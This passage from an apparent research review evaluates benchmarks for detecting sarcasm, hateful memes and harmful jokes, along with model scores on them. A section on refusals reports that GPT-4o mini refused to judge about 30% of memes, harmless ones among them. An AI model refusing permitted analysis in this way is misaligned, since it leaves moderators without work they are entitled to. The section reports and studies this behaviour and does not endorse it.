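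Three years later, iSarcasmEval turned the idea into a competition with 60 teams. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) provided 4,335 English and 3,103 Arabic training texts, plus 1,400 test texts in each language, 200 of them sarcastic. The winning English system combined three language models and was also trained on several other sarcasm datasets. Its F1 of 0.605 was far above the floor, but most teams scored much lower. The organizers' baseline, a standard language model (BERT) with ordinary training, scored 0.348 and still beat 25 of the 43 English entries.

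The English test may also have been easier than iSarcasm. A recruitment platform's rules prevented the organizers from collecting participants' own tweets for it, so they had people write sarcastic texts on request, as they had already done in Arabic. The organizers suspect that such texts contain clearer signs of sarcasm.

In another part of the competition, systems received a sarcastic text and its author's plain rephrasing, and had to identify which was which. The best accuracy was 87% in English and 93% in Arabic, compared with 50% for guessing. Systems are thus fairly good at recognizing sarcastic wording when they can compare it with a plain version, but on a platform they have to judge a post without one.

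### Newer models on the old tests

*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (January 2026) tested general models on tweets from SemEval-2018. With a few labeled examples in the prompt, a GPT model reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.77 on the ironic tweets. The second score may not be directly comparable with the 0.705 from 2018, because the paper's figures imply that about half of its tweets were ironic, compared with 40% in the competition's test set.

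The GPT model caught 78% of the ironic tweets and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If 40% of the tweets had been ironic, those rates would have given an F1 of about 0.71, almost the same as the best system in 2018. The comparison is rough because the competition had removed ambiguous tweets and the newer sample may have been harder. Still, the main change may be convenience, because a general model given a few examples can now match systems that specialists trained on thousands of tweets.

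In the same paper, a general-purpose Gemini model given no examples caught 99% of the ironic tweets but also labeled 94% of the non-ironic ones as ironic, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A few examples raised the score to 0.56. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.698 on SemEval-2018 for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, also without examples. None of these results is a good guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

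*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes a more recent test based on SARC. Each question contains three Reddit posts with replies, and a model must correctly judge whether each of the three replies is sarcastic. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored highest at 38.5%, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 24.0%. If a model's errors on the three replies were independent, these scores would correspond to about 73% and 62% accuracy on each reply.

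Those figures are low for 2025, given how well much simpler programs did in 2017. Khodak and colleagues gave systems two replies to the same comment and asked which was sarcastic. A program that counted pairs of words, without reading the conversation, was right 75.8% of the time. Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, so this doesn't show that the program was better than GPT-4o. People who could see the whole conversation averaged 81.6%, and the majority vote of five people reached 92%.

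### What models learn from one dataset

The word-counting program worked because Reddit users often express sarcasm in similar ways. It treated "obviously," "clearly" and "totally" as signs of sarcasm, and smileys and "lol" as signs of its absence. These cues may not help detect sarcasm outside Reddit.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, tested whether this kind of learning carries over. They used four datasets:

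- MUStARD has 690 lines from television series such as *Friends*, with readers' labels.
- Sarcasm Corpus V2 has 9,386 posts from online debates, also with readers' labels.
- iSarcasmEval has tweets with their authors' labels.
- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC), which the researchers built themselves, has 7,040 replies with labels from both authors and readers.

CSC contains replies that people wrote to imagined situations with a friend or colleague called Steve. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday, although you don't own a plant. Participants typed whatever they would say, and only afterwards rated how sarcastic each of their replies was. Other people then rated the same replies.

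Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three language models on each dataset, which means that they trained existing models further on its examples. They then tested each model on held-out items from the same dataset and on the other three. All of the training data contained equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts. These are the F-scores for BERT, without conversational context and with readers' labels for CSC:

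| Trained on | Tested on CSC | Tested on MUStARD | Tested on debates | Tested on iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | **0.70** | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MUStARD | 0.52 | **0.63** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debates | 0.44 | 0.46 | **0.77** | 0.45 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | **0.59** |

Random guessing scores about 0.5 on balanced data, and most models score close to that or below it on datasets they weren't trained on. The model trained on debates had the best score on its own dataset but did worse than chance on all the others. RoBERTa, a related model, scored 0.80 on the debates and between 0.39 and 0.54 elsewhere. Models trained on CSC generalized best, but they scored no higher than 0.59 on any other dataset.

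Some of the failures may come from too little training rather than reliance on the wrong cues. The models trained on each dataset for only two passes, in batches of 64. For a dataset as small as MUStARD, that is about 14 updates, and RoBERTa scored just 0.44 on MUStARD itself. A model that has barely learned one dataset can't be expected to do well on another. The debate results are more convincing because those models had clearly learned something that didn't transfer.

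Training on more data did not solve the problem. When Jang and Frassinelli trained BERT on all four datasets together, its average F-score was 0.71, below the 0.77 it reached on the debates alone. Similarly, in SemEval-2018, the best team that added outside data scored 0.622, while the best that used only the official data scored 0.724. One team trained on 165,000 examples and scored 0.618. Van Hee and colleagues suggest that the extra data didn't help because other researchers had labeled it differently.

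To see which cues BERT had picked up, Jang and Frassinelli compared two groups of sarcastic texts from each dataset. Only the model trained on that dataset caught the first group, and only the other models caught the second. In the debates, the first group contained more anger, swearing and online slang. In CSC, it had more words of agreement and expressions such as "oh my god." In the television lines, it had more family words. The comparison doesn't show how BERT classified the texts, but it fits the idea that each model had learned the language typical of one setting.

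The labels can also create misleading cues. In the Arabic part of iSarcasmEval, about 40% of the texts in the Nile Basin dialect are sarcastic, compared with 4% of those in Modern Standard Arabic. A model could improve its score considerably by recognizing the dialect, but it would then tend to label Egyptians' texts as sarcastic regardless of their content.

CSC also allows an unusually clean comparison between authors' and readers' labels, since both groups rated the same replies. All three models scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher against readers' labels than against authors' labels. A likely reason is that readers, like models, have to rely on the text and the described situation, while authors also know what they meant. If so, models earn part of a good score on readers' labels by making the same mistakes as the readers. A platform that tests its system only against its reviewers' verdicts would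 not notice those mistakes.

### From detecting sarcasm to judging harm

Researchers often present harassment detection as a use for sarcasm detection. Van Hee and colleagues point out that bullies can use irony to hurt someone without profanity, and a filter that looks for abusive words would miss this. But even a perfect sarcasm detector would label both the dentist reply and the hostile comment that thanks "our new neighbors" after a burglary as sarcastic.

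The debate posts contain real examples of the problem. One author writes, "I find hetero sex disturbing, and an unnatural lifestyle choice." The post appears to ridicule a common attack on gay people by reversing it. A system that took it literally might flag it as hateful toward straight people. The dataset doesn't include the earlier posts that might show whom the author was mocking.

One shortcut is to allow any post that a detector labels sarcastic. Suppose a keyword filter has picked out 2,000 posts about immigrants, of which 500 are sarcastic and 1,500 are sincere. Of these, 200 of the sarcastic posts and 1,000 of the sincere posts are hostile. Suppose also that the detector has the same rates as the GPT model in the January paper, catching 78% of the sarcastic posts and wrongly labeling 27% of the sincere posts as sarcastic, whether or not they are hostile.

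| Rule | Hostile posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all 2,000 posts | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Pass sarcasm, with a perfect detector | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Pass sarcasm, with the real detector | 426 | 431 | 857 |

The perfect detector removes only an eighth of the errors. The real detector adds errors overall, mainly because it labels 270 sincere hostile posts as sarcasm and lets them through. These results depend on the invented numbers, and a platform that cared much more about wrongful flags might still prefer this rule. But the example shows that a detector with a decent benchmark score can make harm judgments worse.

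An LLM judge usually doesn't apply such a rule, and it may reach the right verdict without recognizing the sarcasm. It could flag the comment about the new neighbors, for example, because hostile comments often follow reports of crime. Its score on a sarcasm benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it judges sarcastic posts.

More detailed labels would help if they recorded whom a post attacks and whose view it mocks. iSarcasmEval comes close by separating sarcasm that criticizes an addressee from irony that doesn't, but its categories don't record whether the addressee is a persecuted minority or someone persecuting that minority. Systems also performed poorly at sorting texts into these categories. The best macro-F1 was 0.163, although some categories were so rare in the test set that a few errors could change the score considerably.

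The most direct test would score a system on sarcasm and harm for the same posts. HaHackathon collected humor and offense ratings for the same 10,000 texts, but no sarcasm ratings. The Internet Argument Corpus, the source of the debate posts, comes closer to this. Joshi and colleagues note that its posts have several labels, including sarcasm, and Stephanie Lukin and Marilyn Walker used it in 2013 to build separate classifiers for sarcasm and nastiness. Nastiness still differs from harm under a platform's rules, since a sarcastic reply that humiliates a bigot can be very nasty without being hate speech.

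## Hateful meme benchmarks: reading image and text together

Most meme benchmarks label harm directly, so they are closer than sarcasm benchmarks to the decision a moderator makes. They also add a difficulty, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hostile together. The best-known test of this is the Hateful Memes Challenge, which Facebook's AI researchers released in 2020.

### How the Hateful Memes Challenge works

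*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a meme that is mean rather than hateful. Its caption, "love the way you smell today," is a compliment, and its picture shows a skunk. Neither would offend anyone alone, but together they amount to telling someone that they stink.

For the dataset, the researchers defined hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability, with no exception for jokes. Dehumanizing comparisons, statements of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mockery of hate crimes count as attacks. Attacks on terrorist groups aren't hate speech under this definition, and neither are attacks on celebrities that are unrelated to a protected characteristic.

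The researchers began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then kept about 46,000 that were in English and contained no slurs, nudity, calls to violence or other banned content. They rebuilt these memes by placing the original text over stock photos from Getty Images, which had agreed to let researchers share its pictures. If no photo preserved the original meaning, they dropped the meme.

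Other annotators rated each rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or uncertain. Experts settled the serious disagreements and discarded any meme on which they disagreed themselves. For the hateful memes, annotators then tried to make benign confounders, changing the picture or the caption just enough to make the meme harmless. The skunk meme has one of each kind:

| Picture | Caption | Mean? |
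|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Yes |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | No |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | No |

A model given only the captions has to label both memes with the compliment the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. A model given only the pictures has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

This limits scores on the real test set of 1,000 memes. In 40% of them, the hate comes from the combination of picture and caption, and another 10% are hateful because of the picture or caption alone. Confounders with a changed picture make up 20%, confounders with a changed caption another 20%, and ordinary harmless memes the last 10%. If each of the 200 memes with a changed picture shares its caption with one hateful meme in the test set, a caption-only model makes at least 200 errors and can't score above 80%. The corresponding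 limit for a picture-only model is also 80%.

A model can still classify confounders correctly without understanding how the picture and caption combine. Suppose it gives the skunk 1 point and the roses 0, gives the compliment 1 point and the plain statement 0, and flags any meme with 2 points. It gets all three memes right by adding separate scores for the picture and the caption. To rule this out, the test would also need a caption that is mean with the roses and harmless with the skunk. Combining separate scores did not work well in 2020, however. When Kiela and colleagues averaged the scores of a caption model and a picture model, accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.8% for captions alone.

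### Scores from 2020 to 2026

For a human baseline, a new group of trained, non-expert annotators labeled the test set with 84.7% accuracy. The best model, a version of Visual BERT that processes the picture and caption together, reached 69.5%. An earlier version of the paper gave the model's accuracy as 64.7%, and *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), the third-placed competition entry, quotes that figure. Measuring from the lower number makes later progress look about five points larger.

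More than 3,300 people entered the competition. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the top entry had an AUROC of 0.845. AUROC measures how well a system ranks memes and is usually higher than the system's accuracy, so this score does not mean the entry matched the human accuracy of 84.7%. The system in *MemeTAG* (2026), for example, had an AUROC of 0.822 but an accuracy of 74.1%. The competition also used a harder test set. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), another prize-winning entry, the set's 2,000 memes included confounders that the organizers chose because Visual BERT got them wrong.

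*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the highest accuracy published that year, 83.5%. It starts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model that scored 63.4% without special training. The training method, ProKDA, imitates how annotators learn the job. The model is trained first on background for each training meme, drawn partly from Wikipedia, then on giving verdicts, and finally on the memes where its verdicts were least certain. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy to 75.6%. Adding the background stage raised it to 81.9%, and the final review brought it to 83.5%. The gain from background knowledge suggests that many of the model's errors came from missing references rather than from misreading the image.

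| System | Year | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture-only model | 2020 | 52.7% | 0.537 |
| Caption-only model | 2020 | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Visual BERT | 2020 | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| Competition winner (harder test set) | 2020 | – | 0.845 |
| MemeTAG | 2026 | 74.1% | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no special training | 2026 | 63.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ProKDA | 2026 | 83.5% | – |
| Trained annotators | 2020 | 84.7% | – |

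On a test of 1,000 memes, a score of 83.5% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the best system of 2026 scores about the same as the annotators of 2020. But those annotators were not experts, and they disagreed with the official label on 15% of the memes. Some of those labels may be debatable, and a model trained on thousands of labels from the same project can learn how the project's annotators tended to settle debatable cases.

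Many published scores are also hard to compare. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that researchers divide the dataset differently and that some choose the best version of their system by its score on the test set. Its own system reached an AUROC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 80.1%, but it was tested on a combined set of 3,140 memes. An older system called ISSUES scored 77.3% in that paper but 70.8% in *MemeTAG*. This 6.5-point difference is much larger than MemeTAG's 1.4-point lead over its closest rival.

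### Training exposure and shortcuts

The memes and their labels have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them during general training. This exposure probably explains little of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance. Before any special training, it scored 63.4%, about the same as a caption-only model in 2020, and a model that had memorized the labels should have scored well above that. But this result is not evidence about other models, particularly closed ones whose training data is secret.

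Shortcuts are a more serious concern. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had made most of the harmless captions just by describing the picture, as in "skunks have a very particular smell." A model could learn to treat captions that describe the picture as safe. That rule would help with the 20% of test memes that have a changed caption, but it has little to do with hate. It could be dangerous on a real platform, where hateful captions can also describe the picture.

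Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, tested whether models that do well on standard datasets also do well on other memes. They built 5,000 memes that combine 25 ways of expressing hate with 10 target groups, so that a model can't treat the mention of one group as a sign of a particular kind of attack. Models that were highly accurate on the standard datasets did little better than chance on these memes. The researchers conclude that the models had relied on quirks of the standard datasets.

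Another explanation is that the models had the necessary skills but drew the line between hateful and harmless in a different place. Some evidence supports this. Adjusting the models with only 500 examples raised macro-F1 by about 30 points, a gain that seems too large to come from learning to read memes from scratch. But the 500 examples came from just 50 base memes, so the models may have learned quirks of the new dataset instead. On either explanation, a high score on Hateful Memes is weak evidence of how well a system will do on a different collection.

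### What rebuilt memes leave out

Rebuilding the memes removed much of what makes real ones hard to judge. Stock photos replaced the pictures that people reuse from meme to meme, so judging them doesn't require knowledge of what a particular character usually stands for. Memes that depended on one irreplaceable picture were left out. The dataset also supplies the caption as text, whereas a platform's system would have to extract it from the image, sometimes from a distorted font.

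The memes in these benchmarks also come without a post, comment thread or profile. In a case like the earlier burglary example, a meme could show smiling neighbors with a caption thanking them for "enriching the area." Whether this is hostile would depend on the news story above it. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with 2,455 memes that keep their original posts, so researchers can test a model with and without the post.

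The choice of memes matters too. Half of the test set is hateful, which inflates precision compared with a typical platform. Like the organizers of SemEval-2018, the researchers also dropped items that they couldn't label reliably, and a platform would still have to decide those. The remaining memes have just one label, hateful or not, because Kiela and colleagues considered the line between hateful and offensive content too "murky." (*Beyond Hate* (2026) has since relabeled memes from the dataset to separate incivility from intolerance.)

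For these reasons, a score of 83.5% is limited evidence about moderation. It shows that a small model can learn to combine a picture and a caption under one definition of hate, but not how the model would handle a meme whose meaning comes from last week's news or a small community's joke.

### What later datasets add

Some later datasets focus on one kind of hate. MAMI, from a 2022 competition, covers memes that demean women. Without special training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did even worse on MAMI than on Hateful Memes, with 56.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.3%. If half of the test memes are misogynous, these figures imply that it gave about nine in ten memes the same label. ProKDA raised both scores to 83.1%.

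HarMeme covers harm more broadly, including harm that doesn't involve hate. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, list 3,544 memes about COVID-19 in one part of the dataset and 3,552 about US politics in the other. One COVID-19 meme counts as harmful because it refers to drinking disinfectant.

HarMeme has no benign confounders, which makes the COVID-19 part much easier for a model that doesn't combine picture and text. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, a model that received only the image classified 84.2% of the COVID-19 memes correctly, compared with 89.4% for the paper's full system. The image-only model may have used some of the text visible in the image, so the result doesn't show that the words are irrelevant. But a high score on this part is poor evidence that a system can interpret picture and text together.

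The politics part has a worse flaw. Many memes appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a system could score well by remembering them. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* removed the duplicates, which left 1,715 memes, less than half of the original number. Its system then scored only 67.6%. Any earlier result on the uncleaned version probably overstates how well the tested system would do on new memes.

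*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to Arabic. The researchers collected memes from four social media platforms, used an AI model, Gemma 3, to sort a pool of 71,000, and picked 5,000 for three native speakers to label. Of these, 1,850 (37%) are hateful, and the labelers agreed closely on which ones were (kappa of 0.91). Sorting with Gemma gave the researchers enough hateful memes to study, but memes whose hostility it missed may be underrepresented. If so, the dataset could have too little of the implicit hate that gives AI systems the most trouble.

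AHA-Memes has labels for humor and sarcasm, but annotators could use them only for memes that were not hateful. They gave 1,393 memes the sarcasm label and 1,331 the humor label. Hateful memes instead have labels for the type of attack, and 1,007 count as mocking. A hateful meme can mock a group through sarcasm, but annotators had no way to record that. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat sarcasm as a sign that a meme is harmless.

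*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,049 memes from a Reddit community for suicide-related memes. Most use irony, metaphor or wordplay, and only 146 contain no figurative expression. The paper cites earlier findings that such memes can help people cope, but can also hide distress or upset viewers. A rule against hate speech would not help here, because the person at risk may be the meme's author or a viewer rather than the target of an attack.

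Psychology and computing researchers labeled each meme by the severity of the suicidal thoughts or behavior in it, using categories from a clinical scale. The best model had a macro-F1 of 71.6% on predicting severity and 70.2% on identifying the figurative language. Chen and colleagues also ran three moderation tools on the memes. Among memes about suicide attempts, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety flagged 66% for self-harm, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 58%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 43%. Among memes at the lowest severity level, Azure and Llama Guard each flagged 30%, and OpenAI's model flagged 14%.

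Azure also tended to give figurative memes lower severity scores than literal memes that the annotators rated at the same level, which fits the concern that a joking form makes serious content look milder. But the figurative memes may have differed in other ways, such as using fewer explicit words, so this isn't a controlled test. The dataset also has no labels for whether a meme is harmful, so the flag rates don't show which tool was right. A tool that flagged every joke about depression would score highly on sensitivity but could drive away people who use the community for support.

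### Figurative meaning and faithful explanations

Benchmarks for harm show only whether the verdict was right. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, looked at an earlier step, whether models recognize that a meme means something other than what it literally says. They tested eight open vision-language models from the Aya, Gemma and Qwen families on parts of three datasets:

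- The test set of FigMemes has 1,542 political memes from the message board 4chan, with labels for six kinds of figurative meaning: allusion, exaggeration, irony, metaphor, contrast, and giving human or animal traits to something else.
- The validation set of Memotion 2, a part that developers normally use for tuning models, has 1,500 memes with labels for sarcasm.
- The sample from MET-Meme has 2,108 English memes, half of them metaphorical because the researchers drew an equal number of literal ones.

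The models found figurative meaning in almost every meme. The largest model from each family assigned at least one kind of figurative meaning to nearly all of the 495 memes from FigMemes that have none. The annotators chose an average of 0.93 kinds per meme, while the precision and recall of these three models imply that they averaged between 2.7 and 3.3.

None of the eight models detected sarcasm in Memotion 2 noticeably better than a system that called every meme sarcastic. Such a system would have an F1 score of 0.634, because 46% of the memes are sarcastic, and the models scored between 0.626 and 0.635. They did slightly better on metaphor, with scores from 0.667 to 0.709, but calling every meme metaphorical would score 0.667.

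Zhou and colleagues also removed either the text or the picture and found that, for irony, the models relied mainly on the text. The F1 score of the largest Qwen model fell from 0.65 to 0.23 without the text, but only to 0.62 without the picture. (One passage of the paper states the reverse, but its scores and conclusion both support this finding.) Most of the irony in these political memes may be in the captions. But if the models instead make too little use of the pictures, they will have trouble with memes like the skunk, whose caption sounds sincere.

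The models also had to explain their answers. Two raters scored the explanations for 90 memes from 0 to 4. The explanations usually agreed with the model's label but were weaker at giving concrete evidence for it, such as naming the target of the sarcasm. Most models scored lowest on conveying what the person who posted the meme meant. Both Aya models and the smallest Gemma model averaged below 2 on this. The raters had to guess at that meaning themselves, and one of them was the paper's first author, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable.

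A correct label did not guarantee a correct explanation. One meme shows water spilling before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. Every model correctly labeled it metaphorical but overlooked the spill and explained that it was about absorbing information. In another case, the largest Qwen model labeled a cheerful meme about planning as sarcastic and then wrote that it contained no sarcasm. Some explanations were convincing even though they supported a label that the annotators had rejected, which may be due as much to the ambiguity of the memes as to the models.

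The study didn't test harm judgments, so it can't show how these mistakes affect moderation. A model that looks for hidden meanings everywhere may find an insult in an innocent meme or excuse a sincere insult as irony. Models can also miss the hidden meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B perfectly described the literal content of a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed the cruel irony that made it hateful.

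### When a model refuses to judge

Models sometimes refuse to analyze a meme at all. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to analyze the picture, then the text, then the two together, and finally to give a verdict. For 144 (30%) of the 487 memes with usable results, the model gave only a refusal, such as an apology that it couldn't assist.

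To find out why, the researchers sent the image from each of these 144 memes again with a neutral request to analyze it. The model again refused 72 of them, so the researchers concluded that the images had triggered those refusals. It accepted the other 72, so they attributed their original refusals to the text. They think separate filters for images and text block a meme before the model can consider the two together. This would bring back the weakness that benign confounders were meant to expose.

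Some of the blocks do look like mistakes. One blocked meme used a common picture of a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio. Another, which the dataset labels as not hateful, had a caption about the "evolution" of Indians after independence in 1947. The model easily described the image in that meme when the separate text was left out.

The evidence for two separate filters is weaker than the even split suggests. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, so some of the refusals they blame on the text may have been reactions to the combination, as would happen in a system that reads both together. Images in this dataset also normally have the caption printed on them, so sending "only the image" may not have removed the words. The second request was also worded differently, which alone could have changed the response. The results show that the model often refused memes it should have been able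 to judge, but they don't establish where in the system the refusals came from.

When GPT-4o mini did give verdicts, it seems to have flagged too many memes. The researchers report that it caught 113 of 125 hateful memes but also flagged 104 harmless ones. These counts are hard to interpret because they are supposed to exclude refusals but add up to 487, the total with refusals included. In *MemeLogos* (2026), which used a different test, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 flagged too few. It caught only 57% of the harmful memes, though 87% of those it flagged were harmful.

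Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because safety filters might block responses to the most harmful memes. A platform has to judge those memes, so it must decide how to treat a refusal. If it treats refusals as flags, it will remove the laughing DiCaprio meme. If it treats them as passes, anyone who learns what triggers a refusal can use it to get a hateful meme through.

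## Do larger and newer models close the gap?

Newer models are somewhat better than older ones at recognizing harm in written English jokes, but published tests show little similar progress on memes. Making a model larger helps mainly when researchers also train it for the task. These conclusions apply to models released up to about spring 2026, though much of the evidence comes from older models.

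Researchers have compared small and large models from the same family, older and newer generations, models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and large general models with small ones trained for the task. Many comparisons involve more than one of these differences. GPT-5.2, for example, is newer than GPT-4o and also reasons before it answers, so a difference between their scores could come from either change.

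### Size within a family

The clearest evidence on size comes from models released between 2020 and 2023. In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) fine-tuned models on 13,668 Reddit replies about politics from the SARC dataset and tested them on another 3,406. The people who wrote the replies had marked half of them as sarcastic. The GPT-3 models had between 0.4 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the two Llama 2 models had 7 and 13 billion.

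Accuracy rose with model size in both families. The largest GPT-3 model reached 0.81 and the larger Llama 2 model 0.83. The average person in Khodak and colleagues' study also scored 0.83 on this topic, but had the easier task of choosing between two replies.

The best Llama model had less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 model, which was three years older. Size is therefore a poor guide when comparing models from different families. The comparison favors Llama somewhat, because Gole and Miranskyy tried 108 training configurations for each Llama model but used default or recommended settings for GPT-3.

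Without fine-tuning, a larger model can do worse. Xu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Hateful Memes, MAMI and PrideMM, a set of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Dataset | 3B, prompted | 7B, prompted | 3B, fine-tuned | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 62.0% | 60.2% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| MAMI | 57.4% | 47.3% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
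| PrideMM | 64.2% | 51.1% | 74.4% | 77.7% |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one on all three datasets when prompted, but better on all three after ordinary training on labels. A likely reason is that the larger model could already interpret many of the memes but set the threshold between hateful and harmless in the wrong place, which training then adjusted. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

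Sharshar and colleagues conclude in *Harm or Humor* that scaling up models isn't enough for deep understanding of harmful jokes. Their comparison doesn't test this directly, because no two of the models differ only in size.

### Newer models against older ones

A new release can be worse than the one it replaces. Gole and Miranskyy tested three 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on detecting sarcasm, without giving them examples. Scores rose between some releases and fell between others. The June version of GPT-4 had the best result, ahead of the later November version. Its accuracy was 0.70 and its F1 was 0.75, which together imply that it caught about 90% of the sarcastic replies but called half of the sincere ones sarcastic.

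*Harm or Humor* offers a more recent comparison and measures harm directly. It contains 3,000 written jokes (2,000 in English and 1,000 in Arabic), 6,005 memes (3,701 in English and 2,304 in Arabic) and 1,202 short videos. Seven annotators labeled each item, and the majority vote set its label. The table covers two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The recall figures are as published, and the shares of safe items wrongly flagged were calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

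| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English text** | | | | |
| Implicit harm caught | 78.7% | 87.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Explicit harm caught | 79.4% | 90.4% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Safe jokes flagged | 5% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| **English memes** | | | | |
| Implicit harm caught | 45.1% | 49.7% | 33.7% | 10.5% |
| Explicit harm caught | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.2% | 61.3% |
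| Safe memes flagged | 12% | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| **Arabic text** | | | | |
| Implicit harm caught | 47.1% | 71.9% | 62.4% | 47.8% |
| Explicit harm caught | 65.6% | 85.6% | 77.8% | 69.4% |
| Safe jokes flagged | 2% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| **Arabic memes** | | | | |
| Implicit harm caught | 42.0% | 42.0% | 41.9% | 23.3% |
| Explicit harm caught | 46.8% | 47.4% | 68.7% | 43.7% |
| Safe memes flagged | 4% | 8% | 3% | 0% |

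OpenAI's newer model caught more implicit harm than its older one in English and Arabic text, slightly more in English memes, and no more in Arabic memes. Google's newer model caught less than its predecessor in all four categories. On implicitly harmful English memes, recall fell from 33.7% to 10.5%.

A model can raise its recall just by flagging more of everything, so recall alone can't show whether it has become better at judging jokes. ALLaM-7B, a small model built for Arabic and English, caught 92% of the implicit harm in Arabic text, far more than GPT-5.2. But its accuracy of 55.8% implies that it also flagged about 76% of the safe jokes.

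Signal detection theory has a standard measure for separating these two things, called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell harmful items from safe ones, and a higher value means that it separates them better, however readily it flags. The calculation assumes that the model's underlying scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, so small differences mean little. For implicit harm, the figures above give these values:

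| d′ for implicit harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| English memes | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Arabic text | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | – |
| Arabic memes | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

(Gemini 3 Pro has no value for Arabic text because it flagged no safe jokes there. Its value for Arabic memes rests on about three wrongful flags.)

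On English text, both newer models separated harmful jokes from safe ones slightly better than the older models. Gemini 3 Pro caught fewer harmful jokes only because it flagged so few jokes overall. On English memes, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o at telling implicit harm from safe content. It caught more of the harmful memes but also wrongly flagged more of the safe ones. Its large gain in recall on Arabic text also came with more wrongful flags.

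Most of Gemini 3 Pro's drop in recall on English memes also seems to come from a higher threshold for flagging harm. Its recall fell even on explicit harm, which takes little inference to recognize. Sharshar and colleagues found that its explanations often described harmful jokes as benign humor. The lower d′ suggests that it also became somewhat worse at recognizing implicit harm, but by much less than the drop in recall from 33.7% to 10.5% implies.

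On videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 66.7% of the implicit harm, Gemini 3 Pro 62.4%, GPT-5 Pro 61.2% and GPT-4o 41.8%. These figures are less reliable because GPT-5 Pro's published recall and accuracy imply that it correctly labeled about 175 videos as safe, but the dataset contains only 165 safe videos.

### What a low score on *Harm or Humor* means

A model can understand a joke and still disagree with the annotators about whether it is harmful, because their guideline covered any sensitive theme that could cause discomfort. Elsewhere, Sharshar and colleagues define harmful jokes more narrowly, as jokes that use these themes to demean or target someone.

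In one English joke, a wife asks whether having a penis is fun, and her husband answers that it has its ups and downs. The annotators labeled the joke harmful because of the innuendo. GPT-5.2 identified the innuendo but classified the joke as harmless because it demeaned nobody, which would be the right decision on many platforms.

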